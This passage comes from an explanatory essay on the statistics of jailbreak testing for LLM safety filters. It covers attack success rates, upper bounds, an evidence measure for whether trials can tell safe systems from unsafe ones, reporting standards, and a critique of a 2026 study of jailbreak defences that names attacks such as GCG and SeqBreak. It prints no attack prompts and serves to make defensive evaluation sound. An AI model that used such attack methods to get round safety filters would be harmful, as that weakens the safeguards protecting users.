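Dividing 300 goals among three copies gives the best comparison, but it triples the upper limit for the deployed filter because only 100 of the attacks test that copy.

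A team that wants only a bound on rare failures does not need a second defence or spare copies. It could spend 100 runs checking the attacks on the undefended system and 1,100 on the deployed filter, with a new goal each time. If the team split the 1,100 runs equally between the two attack sources and no attack succeeded, the upper limit would be about 0.5% for each source. Using all 1,100 on its own generator would lower that source's limit to 0.27% but give no limit for the other.

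When estimating a simple average, testing a new goal helps more than rerunning an old one, but results from studies of human ratings are mixed on whether this holds more generally. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using fewer items with more responses each, sometimes as many as 100, could make significance tests more reproducible. The two studies measured reliability differently, so a team should choose its reliability measure before deciding how to split its runs between new goals and repeats.

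A small pilot can show where the variation comes from. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) ran one on a safety benchmark with three judges. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the wording of the judging prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The largest design, with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats, reduced it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost. On a multiple-choice test, which needs no judge, most of the variance came from the questions, so adding questions was more worthwhile. Averaging over judges would not help the filter team if all the judges made the same mistake.

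### When more runs add nothing

More runs help only if the attacks succeed at different rates against a safe system and an unsafe one. Kaur measures this difference with

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

where q₁ is the probability that one trial succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ is the same probability for a safe one. If n independent trials all fail, they provide nκ bits of evidence, and each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe (provided q₁ is larger than q₀).

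A high ASR alone doesn't make an attack a good test. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 10% of the time against safe ones. A single failed trial then provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the system is safe, cutting the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the attack succeeded 85% of the time against safe systems, five failed trials would provide only 2.92 bits. If it succeeded 90% of the time against both, κ would be zero, and no number of trials would distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones.

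An attack that always fails has the same problem. The team needs to tell whether its filter recognises harmful requests or only the generator's template. Its own attacks fail against both kinds of filter, so q₁ and q₀ are both zero, and same-source failures provide no evidence for this distinction, whether there are 60 or 6,000. If independent attacks would succeed 70% of the time against the template filter and 5% of the time against the filter that recognises harmful requests, each failed attack would provide log₂(0.95/0.30), or about 1.7 bits. Two failures would cut the odds that the team has the template filter to about a tenth of their previous value.

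Kaur recommends estimating q₁ with a positive control, a system known to have the weakness being tested for. The undefended chatbot can be the control for testing whether the filter has any effect. To test whether the filter recognises only a template, the team would need a deliberately narrow filter as the control. The trials must also be independent. If an attacker sends 100 messages and bases each one on the reply to the previous one, Kaur counts the campaign as one trial.

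### What a report must state

A reader can repeat these calculations if the report gives:

- the attack goals, the population they represent, how the team chose them, and which ones are related;
- each attack source, and anything it shares with the data or methods used to build the defence;
- the number of attempts per goal, the total query budget, and whether the attacks adapted to the defence;
- what each seed controls, which goals ran under it, and which runs are missing;
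- the exact version and settings of the system, with and without the defence;
- the judge, its settings, and its error rates for each source and system;
- successes and trials for every combination of source, seed and system, with the outcome for each goal;
- the share of harmless messages that the defence blocks.

A file with one row per run is the simplest way to provide most of this. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the logged data from earlier studies was not detailed enough to reanalyse.

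### The list applied to a published test

Luo and Han's September 2026 study of jailbreak defences meets many of the criteria on this list. It uses 100 public requests from JailbreakBench, names its judge and the judge's settings, and publishes its code. Each attack has the same query budget with and without a defence. The main measure of a defence is the share of attack successes it removes, averaged over the attacks.

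The study also has a strong control in its undefended results. It first tests defences on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, where the five selected attacks had succeeded on 91% to 100% of goals without a defence. Luo and Han chose these models partly because high starting success rates leave more room for a defence to show an effect.

High starting rates can also hide an effect when an attack has many attempts. The SeqBreak attack had 36 queries per goal and succeeded on every goal. If a defence reduced the attack's chance of success per query from 90% to 12%, and the queries were independent, the ASR would fall only from 100% to about 99%. Single-query scores would show the improvement, but the table of undefended results gives only the score for the full query budget.

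That table also lacks confidence intervals and outcomes for individual goals. The description of the method groups attacks by how they work but doesn't identify which ones the defences' developers had used for tuning, so readers can't pick out the same-source results. The description mentions that judges make mistakes but gives no error rates for each attack and defence. According to the set-up, all the jailbreak tests use one set of 100 goals. If the same goals were used to select the defences and to score the final combinations, the winning scores are probably somewhat too good.

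Averaging over attacks can also hide a weakness, as in the 2017 image competition. A defence that removed all the successes of four attacks but none of the fifth's would score 80%, the same as one that removed 80% of each attack's successes.

### Cost and secrecy

A crossed test of two sources on two systems takes four times as many runs as a test of one source on one system, which may be too many for a small team. But for an attack such as GCG, nearly all the computation goes into building the attack input, and sending the finished input to a second system adds only one response and one verdict. The filter team can save more by running each attack once on the unfiltered chatbot and separately checking whether the filter would have blocked the message. No such shortcut exists for adaptive attacks, so the team may have to run them on fewer goals.

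Even a small independent test would have exposed the filter's weakness. If independent attacks really succeed 30% of the time, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 20 will succeed.

If the attacks are published, developers may train on them and inflate later scores. Readers can still repeat the calculations without the attack texts if each row of the results file includes a goal number, source, seed, system and verdict. Maple and colleagues keep some of their test material secret, and according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme NIST announced in July 2026 also uses datasets that model developers can't access.

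Keeping test cases secret makes some errors harder to find. Chouldechova and colleagues could find the harmless requests among the 160 only because the earlier study had published the set. A team could publish its goals and keep the attack inputs private, or publish a random half of the inputs and withhold the rest. If a later defence did much better on the published half, the likely reason would be that it had been trained on those attacks.
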